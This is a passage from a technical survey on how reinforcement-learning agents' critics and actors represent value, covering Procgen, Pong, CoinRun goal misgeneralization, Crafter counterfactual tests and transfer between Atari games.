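The design raised the average reward in CoinRun from 7.75 with an ordinary critic to 9.16 with several candidates and 9.62 with the additional loss. In FruitBot the reward rose from 7.33 to 18.32 and then 23.08, but in Jumper it barely changed. An earlier paper, *Enhanced Scene Specificity with Sparse Dynamic Value Estimation* (Singh and Zheng, 2020), found that agents tended to score higher when their critics relied more clearly on one candidate. The correlation was above 0.5 in most of the games tested.

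Each candidate value comes from its own output on the same features, so each can have its own value direction. When the critic switches candidates, the direction that represents value can change. A probe fitted on CoinRun states with moving enemies might then fail on CoinRun states with wide valleys. For a critic like this, a failed transfer between two games would be hard to interpret without first testing transfer between situations in the same game. The published analyses describe what the candidates respond to, but not the angles between their directions.

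*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) explains why separate estimates might help. Suppose the same picture appears equally often in an easy level, where its value is 8, and a hard level, where its value is 4. A critic that can't tell the levels apart will learn to estimate 6. In the easy level, a return of 7 is worse than average for the current policy, but training will reinforce the action that led to it because 7 is more than 6. In the hard level, a return of 5 is better than average, but training will discourage the action because 5 is less than 6.

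Their remedy is to tell the critic, but not the actor, which level it is in during training. The better of two versions has a critic with multiple heads, so different levels can have different value directions. Across all 16 Procgen games, with a separate agent for each, this version raised the average normalized return on unseen levels by 40.8%. The actor plays unseen levels without the critic.

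The gain doesn't show that levels need different directions, because the critic also received information that the picture didn't contain. Two levels of CoinRun can look the same on screen, so a critic that sees only the picture may average their values. Atari games such as Pong and Seaquest look different, so a critic shared across them can usually identify the game from the picture and doesn't need a separate output for each game just to avoid this averaging.

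## Probes of critics and policy networks within single games

An agent can choose its actions well without representing how well the game is going. Suppose two actions have values of 5 and 4 in one state and 105 and 104 in another. The first action is better by 1 in both states, so the agent should take it in both. The states differ in value by about 100, but this doesn't affect the choice, so the actor can discard it. The actor's training signal also omits this difference, because the same policy gives the same advantages in both states.

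An actor may still contain information about value. In Pong, the position of the ball affects both the best move and the chance of losing the point, so features that help choose the move also help predict the return. Researchers therefore have to measure what actors contain, and so far they have mostly studied agents that play one game each. Those measurements can at least establish whether an actor contains anything that could be shared across games.

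### What an actor can leave out

Garcin and colleagues use an imaginary assembly line to show how different the needs of an actor and a critic can be. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each one. Correct decisions earn more than mistakes. The episode ends when the agent accepts a defective part or the parts run out. Levels differ in their part specifications and in the number and order of parts.

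If each correct decision earns a reward of 1 and rewards aren't discounted, the value under perfect play is the number of parts left. A critic can be accurate with one internal state for each possible count. An actor needs only two internal states, "accept" and "reject", however long the level is. If an actor received only the critic's count, its input would show how many parts remained but not whether the current part was defective. Garcin and colleagues conclude that its best policy would be to reject everything so that the episode doesn't end early.

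The count of remaining parts also depends on the length of the level, and it is predictable because it always falls by one at each step. The actor's state lacks this regularity, since whether one part is good doesn't help predict whether the next one will be.

The example assumes that each representation is as small as possible. Ordinary training doesn't require that, so a real actor may keep plenty of information it doesn't need.

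### Measuring information in Procgen agents

To find out what trained networks keep, Garcin and colleagues trained agents on all 16 Procgen games with three algorithms: PPO, PPG (from *Phasic Policy Gradient*), and DCPG, a close relative of PPG that uses delayed value targets (from *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Each algorithm came in two versions, one with a shared torso and one with decoupled torsos.

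Each agent trained on 200 levels of a single game for 25 million steps. The published figures average over the 16 games, but no network had to represent value in more than one game. The results can therefore tell us about value representation across levels of the same game, but not across different games.

The study measures mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

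I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the agent is equally likely to be in any of 200 levels, the entropy of the level is ln 200, or about 5.3. The mutual information between the features and the level ranges from 0, when they are unrelated, to about 5.3, when the features always identify the level.

The researchers sampled 4,096 moments of each trained agent's play and estimated how much information the torso's features contained about the discounted return that followed, the identity of the level, the action taken between two consecutive frames, and the features of the next frame. The table shows how these estimates change when PPO's actor and critic have separate torsos instead of sharing one.

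| Information about | Actor's torso | Critic's torso |
|---|---|---|
| Value | +37% | +41% |
| Level identity | −20% | +35% |
| Action between two frames | +23% | −48% |
| Features of the next frame | −96% | +324% |

The actor and critic mostly specialized for their own tasks. The critic's features became more specific to the level and more predictable over time, while the actor's became more informative about actions and less informative about the level. However, the decoupled actor's features contained 37% more information about value than those of a torso trained directly on the critic's loss, even though the decoupled actor was trained without any value loss.

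Mutual information measures nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones. A high value means that the return can be predicted from the actor's features, but not necessarily that it rises along a single direction. An actor could therefore score highly and still have no value direction to compare with one from another game.

Level identity matters because it limits how much an agent can overfit. Garcin and colleagues prove that the average return on the training levels exceeds the average over all levels by at most

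√(2D² I / n)

where n is the number of training levels, I is the information about the level in the actor's features, and every value lies between −D/2 and D/2. In a game with a single reward of 10 and 200 training levels, D is 20 and the bound is 2√I. That is about 4.6 points if the features always identify the level and 0 if they are unrelated to it. Reducing the information by 20% lowers the bound by about 11%.

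### Why the separate actor held more value

Decoupled torsos still affect each other in one way, because the critic's estimates go into the advantages that train the actor. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations for the 37%. The actor might have become better at extracting information about value from the picture, or the policy might have started visiting situations where the picture contains more of that information.

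They tested this by dividing the value information in the actor's features by the value information in the observations. The ratio was 89.3% with a shared torso and 90.1% with separate torsos, a difference well within the measurement error. The actor's features therefore contained more value information because its observations did, not because the actor had become better at extracting it. For instance, if the value information in the observations rose from 1 unit to 1.36, the amount in the actor's features would rise by 37%, from 0.893 to about 1.225. For level identity, by contrast, the ratio fell from 65.2% to 52.3%, so the actor's processing did change there.

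A critic can influence what the agent sees because its estimates shape the policy, which determines where the agent goes. Garcin and colleagues believe that the critic steers play towards states that help it learn to predict value. As further evidence, they point to a test in which they gave some critics an extra objective called MICo, which arranges features by differences in value. In most cases, the observations also contained more information about value.

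The shared and decoupled PPO agents also differed in their training schedules, which weakens the comparison between them. The shared network was trained for three passes over each batch of data, the decoupled actor for one, and the decoupled critic for nine. The decoupled agents also scored higher, and better play can change how much information observations contain about return. For example, an agent that never reaches the goal always gets a return of 0, so its observations can't contain any information about return.

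About 90% is a large share for something the actor doesn't need, though only the same measurement on untrained torsos would show how much of it is due to learning.

Other results from the study suggest that having more value information doesn't make actors play better. When Garcin and colleagues applied MICo to PPO's actor, its features' share of the available value information rose to 98.6%, and their share of level information rose from 52.3% to 84.7%. Actors with this objective generally performed worse. Training DCPG's actor to predict the game's dynamics lowered the share of value information from 92.3% to 80.9% and tended to improve performance. However, the estimates have large errors, and each objective also changes things other than the amount of value information.

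### Teaching the actor to predict value

Before this study, researchers had disagreed about whether training an actor's torso to predict value helps or harms it. PPG was designed to do exactly that. It keeps the actor and critic in separate networks and alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, both networks learn as in PPO. After a number of these rounds, 32 by default, an auxiliary phase trains the actor's torso through an extra value head, using the loss

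½(V_aux(s) − target)² + β · KL(old policy, new policy)

The KL term measures how far the action probabilities have moved, and β sets the penalty for moving them. Training therefore makes the torso's features support a value prediction while keeping the agent's behavior nearly the same. The extra head is used only for this. Because it is linear, it gives the actor's last layer a value direction by design, so we can't use a PPG agent to test whether actors develop one by learning to act.

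PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. *Phasic Policy Gradient* attributes this more to the features the actor gains than to the critic's additional training. But performance fell when the auxiliary phases were too frequent, which suggests that learning to predict value also interferes with learning to act.

Raileanu and Fergus argue that value learning in a shared torso makes the network more likely to memorize levels by details such as the black background in their Ninja example. In several games, they trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored better on new levels and had larger value errors. On its own, this correlation is weak evidence that value learning does harm, because training on more levels makes memorization harder and generalization easier anyway.

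A more direct comparison used separate networks for the actor and critic and varied only the additional quantity the actor's torso was trained to predict. In four Procgen games, agents generalized better when the torso predicted advantages than when it predicted values. Advantages don't depend on how high a state's value is, so recognizing the level helps less in predicting them.

The full method, IDAAC, adds a small discriminator network that receives the actor's features for two frames of the same episode and predicts which frame came first. It trains the actor's torso to produce features that don't reveal the order. In a game whose only reward comes at the goal, the number of steps remaining largely determines the value, so this training directly discourages the actor from representing value.

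On a scale where PPO scores 100, the agents compared as follows over all 16 games:

| Agent | What the actor's torso learns besides acting | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPG | To predict value | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| IDAAC without the discriminator | To predict advantages | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | To predict advantages and hide the order of frames | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did better on familiar levels and IDAAC on new ones, but both did far better than PPO. An actor can evidently play well with or without value training. The discriminator added little, so most of IDAAC's gain doesn't depend on removing information about time.

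Garcin and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of value information. For features Z, value V and level L,

I(Z; V) = I(Z; V | L) + [I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | V)]

The term I(Z; V | L) measures the information the features carry about value once the level is known, such as how close the agent is to the goal. The part in brackets measures the information they carry about value by identifying the level, as the black background does. Only information that doesn't depend on recognizing the level is likely to help on new levels.

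The amount of data behind each update affects which kind of feature the actor learns. In this study, each PPO batch contained 16,384 steps (256 from each of 64 copies of the game), while PPG's auxiliary phase pooled 32 such batches, or 524,288 steps. With little data, a detail that happens to coincide with high returns in a few levels can reduce the error considerably, but with more varied data, a feature has to predict return across many levels to reduce the error as much.

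To check this, Garcin and colleagues varied the amount of data in PPG's auxiliary phase. Information about level identity in the actor increased mainly because of the additional training updates, regardless of how varied the data was. Information about value and the agent's score increased only with large, varied batches. This explains why value training helps PPG and why Raileanu and Fergus found that it harms PPO, which uses small batches for value updates.

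Garcin and colleagues found that predicting advantages made no noticeable difference to performance, although it is central to IDAAC. They also found that separating PPO's networks was enough to improve its scores, whereas Raileanu and Fergus cite experiments from the PPG paper in which separate networks learned far less than a shared one. Differences in training schedules, such as the nine passes for the critic, may explain these conflicts.

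The result on batches suggests an experiment with many games. If mixing many levels in each update favors value features common to those levels, mixing many games might favor features common to the games. The analogy is imperfect because recognizing a training level doesn't help on a new level, whereas a multi-game agent keeps playing the same games and can still validly predict return by recognizing which game it is in.

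### Linear probes in Atari and Pong

Finding a value direction requires linear probes, and early probes of trained agents gave weak results. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, probed PPO agents in 22 games. The probes predicted variables in the console's memory, such as object positions, the game score and the number of lives, rather than value. They scored 0.27 on average, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.38 for probes of an untrained network and 0.11 for always guessing the most common answer.

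In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent never earned a reward, training reduced the score from 0.68 to 0.07. These results, which the researchers called preliminary, provide little evidence about value. But they show that reinforcement learning can make a network's features less informative than random ones.

In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for a representation of value itself. They trained PPO agents to play two-player Pong against each other and mostly examined an agent with separate actor and critic networks. Their main probe needs no labels. Pong is zero-sum, so a moment worth v to one player is worth −v to the other. They recorded each moment from both players' viewpoints and searched for a direction along which the two readings were opposite. An extra term in the loss ruled out probes that always output zero.

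This method found value in the late layers of the critic. In the actor, it mostly found which side of the screen the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching. Both features reverse when the viewpoint changes, so they satisfy the same condition as value. The researchers could identify value in the actor only with probes trained on labels.

That pattern would make sense if the actor contained value but represented the ball's position more prominently. However, the labels came from the agent's own value head, a poor critic that predicted roughly even chances until the ball had already passed the paddle, so a supervised probe could match them fairly well by detecting that the ball was out of reach. Dumas and colleagues describe the work as an initial exploration and did not score their probes against either the true returns or the critic's estimates, so there is no way to tell how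 well the actor's probes worked.

The search for opposite readings also works only in two-player games of this kind. For single-player games, the study's discussion section suggests using the rule that a frame's value equals the reward plus the discounted value of the next frame. That rule holds in every game, so it is a natural criterion for testing probes across games, though it requires access to the rewards.

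### A Pong agent with three active neurons

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) describes a Pong agent simple enough to examine neuron by neuron. In most networks, hundreds of neurons could contribute to a value estimate. The agent's image-processing layers kept their random starting weights, and PPO trained only the layers after them. The first trained layer, which the actor and critic share, has 64 neurons, but only three were active in one run.

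Norton measured each neuron's correlation with value and its Fisher ratio, which shows how well the neuron's activity separates the actions "up", "down" and "stay". A ratio near zero means the neuron's activity alone gives almost no information about the action.

| Neuron | Fisher ratio for actions | Correlation with value |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

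Neuron 54 tracks value and barely distinguishes between actions, yet removing it cut the agent's score from 19.4 to 7.4, on a scale from −21 to 21. Norton concludes that neuron 54 encodes value and that the other two neurons mainly support the choice of action.

The drop in score shows that the neuron affects play. The agent doesn't use its value output to choose actions, so the effect must have come through the actor. This result is more interesting than a probe alone because it connects a neuron that tracks value to the agent's actions.

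But neuron 54 may matter for some reason other than tracking value. Neuron 42 correlates with value almost equally well and also separates the actions. A correlation of 0.516 leaves nearly three quarters of the variation in value unexplained. Neuron 54 could instead represent something like the ball's distance, which is of little use for choosing a move on its own but very useful in combination with the other neurons. Removing one of only three active neurons also gives the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

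Norton also reports that a small nonlinear network can predict value from the three neurons combined, with an R² of 0.993. If the target was the agent's own value estimate, a high R² is almost inevitable, because the agent computes that estimate from the same three neurons. The agent is also unusual in having so few active neurons. When Norton trained the image-processing layers as well, between 58 and 64 of the 64 neurons were active in Pong.

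A better test would change neuron 54's activity by small amounts and compare the effects on the actor and critic. Researchers could then test whether similar neurons play the same role in agents for different games, although separately trained networks have no common set of neurons to compare.

### How the learning objective shapes the features

How an agent learns partly determines whether value stands out in its network's features. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) compared DQN, which learns action values and has no separate actor, with PPO. The networks were identical except for their output heads, and both learned to solve the same maze.

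The comparison relies on states that are equivalent by symmetry. In a square of four rooms with the goal in the top right corner, the top left and bottom right rooms are both one step from the goal, so they have the same value. But the agent has to move right from one and up from the other, so an actor has to distinguish the two rooms, which a network that only estimates state values doesn't need to do.

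Halvagal and colleagues recorded the activations for every state in a larger maze and computed the cosine similarity between pairs. In DQN, symmetric states had similar activations, but states that merely called for the same action did not. PPO showed the reverse. Its actor and critic shared a torso, so its features were also trained on value, but this was not enough to organize them mainly by value. PPO's critic also estimated value less accurately than DQN did.

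Of all pairs of states, 2.4% were symmetric and 30% called for the same action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also called for the same action, which could explain some similarity between same-action states in DQN. Only 5% of same-action pairs were symmetric, so symmetry can't explain their similarity in PPO.

DQN and PPO also learn from different data, DQN from a store of old experience and PPO from recent play. As a control, the researchers trained a third agent with SARSA, which learns action values from recent play. Its features resembled DQN's, which suggests that the learning objective caused the difference. The difference also appeared in the cart-pole balancing task and in Pong, where the researchers compared states with their mirror images, though symmetry had a small effect on DQN in Pong.

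PPO's features may still encode value, because cosine similarity between whole activation patterns reflects whatever varies most. Two states with the features (10, 1) and (10, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.93, even if the second feature exactly equals value and a linear probe could read it perfectly. The finding is therefore consistent with the high share of value information that Garcin and colleagues measured in PPO's actors. It suggests that PPO may encode value along directions that vary little, where label-free methods like the one used in Pong would easily miss it.

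Halvagal and colleagues tested whether the difference affects transfer to another game. They trained agents on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, replaced the output heads, and continued training on another. The table compares these agents' average rewards late in training with those of agents trained only on the second game, over three runs each.

| First game → second game | DQN: second game alone | DQN: after first game | PPO: second game alone | PPO: after first game |
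|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong → Breakout | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Space Invaders → Breakout | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Breakout → Pong | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Space Invaders → Pong | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Breakout → Space Invaders | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
| Pong → Space Invaders | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

DQN's average was higher after pretraining in five of the six cases, and PPO's was lower in five. But several of DQN's gains were smaller than the variation between runs, and its one loss was much larger than any gain. The researchers note that this loss occurred in a transfer between games with different axes of symmetry, which fits their explanation. They describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation that still needs a causal test.

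The runs provide even less evidence about a shared format for value because the output heads started from scratch, as in the transfer tests of Scaled Q-learning. DQN could have benefited from features for moving objects or mirrored scenes and still learned an entirely new value direction for the second game.

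## What the critic responds to when the reward is moved

Every ordinary CoinRun level ends on the right, with a coin next to a long wall. A critic that outputs a high value there could be responding to the coin, the wall or the distance the agent has covered. All three predict the same reward in training, so a critic that relies on any of them will be accurate, and a probe fitted to its activations will predict return well. To find out which cue the critic relies on, researchers have to change the game so that the cues no longer appear together.

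### Tracing a value estimate back to objects

In 2020, interpretability researchers examined a CoinRun agent they had trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps. Its network has no memory, so each value estimate depends on a single image, and the actor and critic share every layer except the last. The coin is the only source of reward and the discount factor is 0.999, so the value output is roughly the probability of finishing the level.

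The team used a method called attribution, which divides a value estimate among the features of a hidden layer. They chose the third of five convolutional layers, where they found features that responded to objects. Let a be the layer's activations for one image, and let F be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a value. The calculation scales the activations up from zero to a in ten steps. At each step it measures how sensitive the value is to each activation, then averages these sensitivities and multiplies the average by the activation itself:

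attribution of feature i = aᵢ × average of ∂F/∂aᵢ along the path from 0 to a

The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), apart from a small error from using only ten steps. Suppose a layer has a coin feature c and a buzzsaw feature b, and F = 0.5 + 0.2c − 0.1bc. For an image with c = 2 and b = 1, the value is 0.7. The value's average sensitivity to the coin feature is 0.15, so that feature's attribution is 2 × 0.15 = 0.3. The buzzsaw feature's attribution is −0.1. The two attributions sum to 0.2, which is the difference between the value and its baseline of 0.5.

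The real layer has 32 channels at many positions in the image, so the team grouped the attributions into a few components and identified each one from the image patches that activated it most. Coins usually raised the value, while buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it. The method also explained some errors. In one frame, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the agent itself as a buzzsaw.

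Some attributions had the wrong sign, and the team's best guess at why also applies to the coin and the wall. If the value should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, the network can add 1% each for the coin and the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both versions give the same estimate on every ordinary level, so training doesn't favor either one.

To check their labels, the researchers changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored one component, then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

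| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits mostly affected the intended hazard but didn't make the agent completely blind to it. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.2% of levels at buzzsaws, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

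This is good evidence that the features matter for play, but weaker evidence about the critic. The edited layer feeds both the actor and the critic, and the failure rate measures only what the actor does.

### Varied levels help only with what varies

The same team proposed that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training levels are varied enough in the relevant respect. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's features consistently picked out the same objects and affected value in a sensible way. On average, they accepted about 20% of the features in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. Success on unseen levels rose from about 63% to 99%. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess the number of levels, so the team called the hypothesis highly unproven.

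With 100 training levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through the episode and depended on background objects, which suggests that the network had memorized how long each level takes. Raileanu and Fergus found the same pattern in Ninja. A PPO agent's value estimate rose almost linearly with the number of steps taken when the agent was trained on 200 levels, but not when it was trained on 10,000.

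Training on more levels can therefore stop a critic from relying on memorized timing, but the critic still can't learn whether the reward comes from the coin or the wall if the two appear together in all 100,000 levels.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them on levels where it was in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

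They then tested the critic separately on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

The critic isn't always wrong to ignore a coin, because value depends on the policy. If the agent is going to run past a coin in the middle of a level, that coin adds little to its expected return. But an end wall without a coin gives no reward, so a high value estimate there is clearly wrong.

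This may be compatible with the 2020 team's finding that coins usually raise value. That team studied a different agent, trained for ten times as long, and its mistaken "coin" added only three percentage points. An effect that small could be lost in an average over many images. Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, in which the wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they acknowledge that the coin might still matter somewhat. A comment on an early write-up of the work noted that the agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version. The unfamiliar frames could have affected the attributions.

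Langosco and colleagues next compared the critic with the actor by letting the agent walk through the end wall. In the episode they plotted, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The agent still kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it, whereas an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. The researchers conclude that the critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

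The actor and critic do disagree, but this may not mean they have different goals. Training episodes ended at the coin, so neither learned what to do beyond the wall. Moving right had been a good choice almost everywhere, and the actor may simply have kept doing it. The critic's lower estimates beyond the wall may also be a response to unfamiliar images.

Even so, the result complicates the search for a representation of success. On ordinary levels, a probe for value would have worked well on this critic, but the direction it found could have mostly detected the end of the level. The actor followed neither the coin nor the place that the critic valued most, even though the actor and critic shared most of their network. If a critic's estimate can differ this much from success within one game, a format shared across games might not represent success either.

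### How many exceptions are enough

Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin much less often when it was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, and less often still when it was placed randomly in more of them. They report this only for the agents' behavior. Repeating the critic test on those agents would show whether the critic had also learned to respond to the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the behavior over ten training runs, using another actor-critic algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it mostly hit coins by accident. Training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

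The problem was harder to fix in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, and the agents ignored cheese placed elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a larger and larger region around that corner, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the target in training was a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Color and shape had predicted the reward equally well, so the preference must have come from the network or the way it learns.

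*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical explanation of why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and the stand-in call for different behavior in 1% of training levels. An agent that pursues the stand-in everywhere loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore produce that agent. The proof shows only that this can happen, so it is compatible with the success of 2% randomization in CoinRun.

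One proposed remedy is to choose training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese will then keep meeting mazes where doing so lowers its return. In experiments, existing methods of this kind made goal misgeneralization less common but did not always prevent it.

The same reasoning should apply to a critic. If the coin is away from the wall in only 1% of frames, errors in those frames add little to the critic's average loss. But Shah and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what agents do, so the evidence about the critic in CoinRun comes mainly from one set of experiments.

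### Changing one thing at a time in Crafter

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, published in October 2026, tests a critic more systematically. The researchers trained a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft with a new map in every episode. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond. It also gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls. Its health falls when it runs out of food, water or energy.

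The network receives the map and the agent's inventory as a list of symbols instead of an image, so the researchers could change one item without changing anything else. They froze the critic after 10 billion steps of training, recorded 10,000 episodes, and compared its estimates for altered versions of the same state. Before each comparison, they used the rules of the game to decide which version should have the higher value.

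The water test set the agent's health to 2 or 9 and its internal water level to 0 or 9, and either kept the water visible on the map or replaced it with grass. The benefit of nearby water is the critic's estimate with the water minus its estimate without it. Of the four combinations of health and water level, the benefit should be largest when both are low, and it should be positive there. The critic met that condition in 82.3% of 9,473 states, and in 83.2% of 9,692 states in a similar test with cows as food. Four unrelated random numbers centered on zero would meet it less than a quarter of the time.

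The critic responded more consistently to need than to health. When health was low, the critic assigned water a higher value for an agent that had run out than for one with a full supply in 98.5% of states. When the agent had run out of water, low health raised the value of water in 85.6% of states.

Other tests checked whether the critic distinguished a reward that the agent could see from one that it could collect:

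| Highest value expected for | States that met the condition |
|---|---|
| A diamond and the iron pickaxe needed to mine it, compared with either one alone or neither | 95.6% |
| Iron and the stone pickaxe needed to mine it, compared with either one alone or neither | 87.7% |
| A ripe plant, compared with an unripe one | 99.3% |

This critic did much better than the one in CoinRun. Crafter gives it more chance to learn the distinction, because an agent can come across a diamond before it has the right pickaxe. In CoinRun training, the agent found a coin whenever it reached the end of a level.

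The Crafter critic also relied on a cue for progress. Its estimate started high and fell close to zero as the agent completed achievements. The network has no memory, so the researchers suspected that its estimate of the remaining reward depended on the inventory. They took 10,000 pairs of early and late states, each pair from the same episode, and swapped the inventories. In 89.1% of the pairs, the estimate for both states was lower with the late inventory than with the early one.

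Owning a pickaxe is a sensible cue for the critic to use, because an agent that has one has usually already been rewarded for making it. But this cue can outweigh other information. The critic typically gave a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe, although the agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone. The lower value might be correct, since an agent without a pickaxe may have more rewards still to earn. The rules alone aren't enough to tell whether such estimates are correct. A stronger test would be to resume play from each altered state many times and compare the critic's estimates with the returns that follow.

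In 69% of episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava, and the critic's estimates may also fit this behavior. The agent loses reward when its health drops gradually, but not when it walks into lava. Losing 0.1 now and regaining it 50 steps later has a discounted value of −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about −0.04. Once the achievements are done, ending the episode can therefore be the better choice. The critic's estimate was negative in 72% of the states just before the agent entered lava. But the study gives no comparable figure for other late states, where estimates are also near zero, so this is only weak evidence that the actor and critic agree. All the tests of the critic used an agent from a single training run.

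### Scores and timers on the screen

A displayed score or timer can predict reward without affecting it. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving right. They mapped which parts of the image most affected the agent, and the maps highlighted the timer and background objects. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When the researchers covered the scoreboard during training, average rewards on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The display had evidently helped agents memorize the training levels instead of learning skills that work on new ones.

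Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, changed the displayed score while a trained actor-critic agent was playing Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. They reset the score, randomized it, held it fixed or made it count down. None of these changes affects the rules, but all four affected how much reward the agent collected, often because it died earlier. Maps of the important image areas looked much the same in every condition, so they could not have revealed the effect alone. Of 46 claims about agents that Atrey and colleagues found in earlier papers using such maps, only three had support from additional experiments.

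More recent work suggests that agents commonly rely on cues like these. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested Atari agents on simplified versions of the games they had learned. Performance dropped sharply across several algorithms and network designs, and the researchers attribute this to the agents' use of shortcuts. Like the Sonic and Amidar experiments, these tests measured behavior, so they don't show how the critics' estimates changed.

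### Testing a direction shared by many games

Cues like these could also explain a value direction that works across games, even held-out ones. In CoinRun, Ninja and the cheese maze, the reward comes at the goal, so a direction that represents "the episode is nearly over" could predict return in all three. Testing the direction on Crafter would reveal this shortcut, because value there is usually close to zero late in an episode.

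A more general test changes the cue and the reward separately. Suppose a researcher has found a direction w that predicts return in several games. They alter one thing in a state s to get s′, and measure the shift along w, which is w · f(s′) − w · f(s). They then let the agent play on from both states many times and compare the average returns. If the direction represents expected return, the shift should match the change in average return, up to a scale factor for each game.

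In CoinRun, removing the coin from the end of the level cuts the remaining return to zero. A direction that barely shifts is responding to something else, such as the wall. Changing the score display for a single frame should have little effect on return, so a large shift would suggest the direction depends on the display. If the change lasts, the return may change too. The Amidar agent played worse when its display was wrong, so its true value fell even though the rules hadn't changed.

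An altered picture may also disturb the network just because it looks unfamiliar. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend changing the game's state and letting the game draw the picture, instead of painting over pixels. Another option, following Song and colleagues, is to train a second agent with the displays covered in every game. If both agents develop a common value direction, the displays can't fully explain it.

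The actor needs to be tested separately, because a direction that passes these tests in the critic could still fail in the actor. In CoinRun, moving the coin and opening the wall showed that the actor and critic of one agent responded to different things.

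## Whether value learned on some tasks helps on others

If critics represent value in one format across tasks, a critic trained on some tasks should start ahead of an untrained critic on new ones. Many transfer experiments have used games and robots, but few test this prediction, because most copy several parts of an agent at once.

### Where a head start can come from

Pretraining may help an agent learn a new game faster by giving it features that pick out moving objects, a model of how the game responds to actions, or a policy that already explores sensibly. None of these requires value to have the same format in both games, so the transfer results for BRC, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer and Scaled Q-learning don't by themselves show a shared format.

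Failed transfer is just as hard to interpret. A critic's estimate depends on both its features and its readout, so a shared readout doesn't help in a new game if the features don't respond to that game's objects. Long training can also make a network worse at learning new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. A critic with this problem could do worse than a newly initialized one even if its format for value suited the new task.

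Keeping the old value head may also save little training time, even when it is right for the new task. A linear head on 512 features has only 513 parameters, which can probably be relearned quickly if the features are good.

The most informative experiments therefore keep the policy and its features fixed and change only the critic. They also measure performance before the critic trains on the new task, when a shared format should help most.

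### Learning a new Atari game after copying experts

Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to copy DQN agents on 13 Atari games, then used it as the starting point for learning seven others. They found it difficult to copy the agents' action values directly because their range varied so much between games, so they trained the network to match action probabilities, much as Rusu and colleagues did in *Policy Distillation*. For each new game, they removed the output layer and trained the rest of the network as an ordinary DQN.

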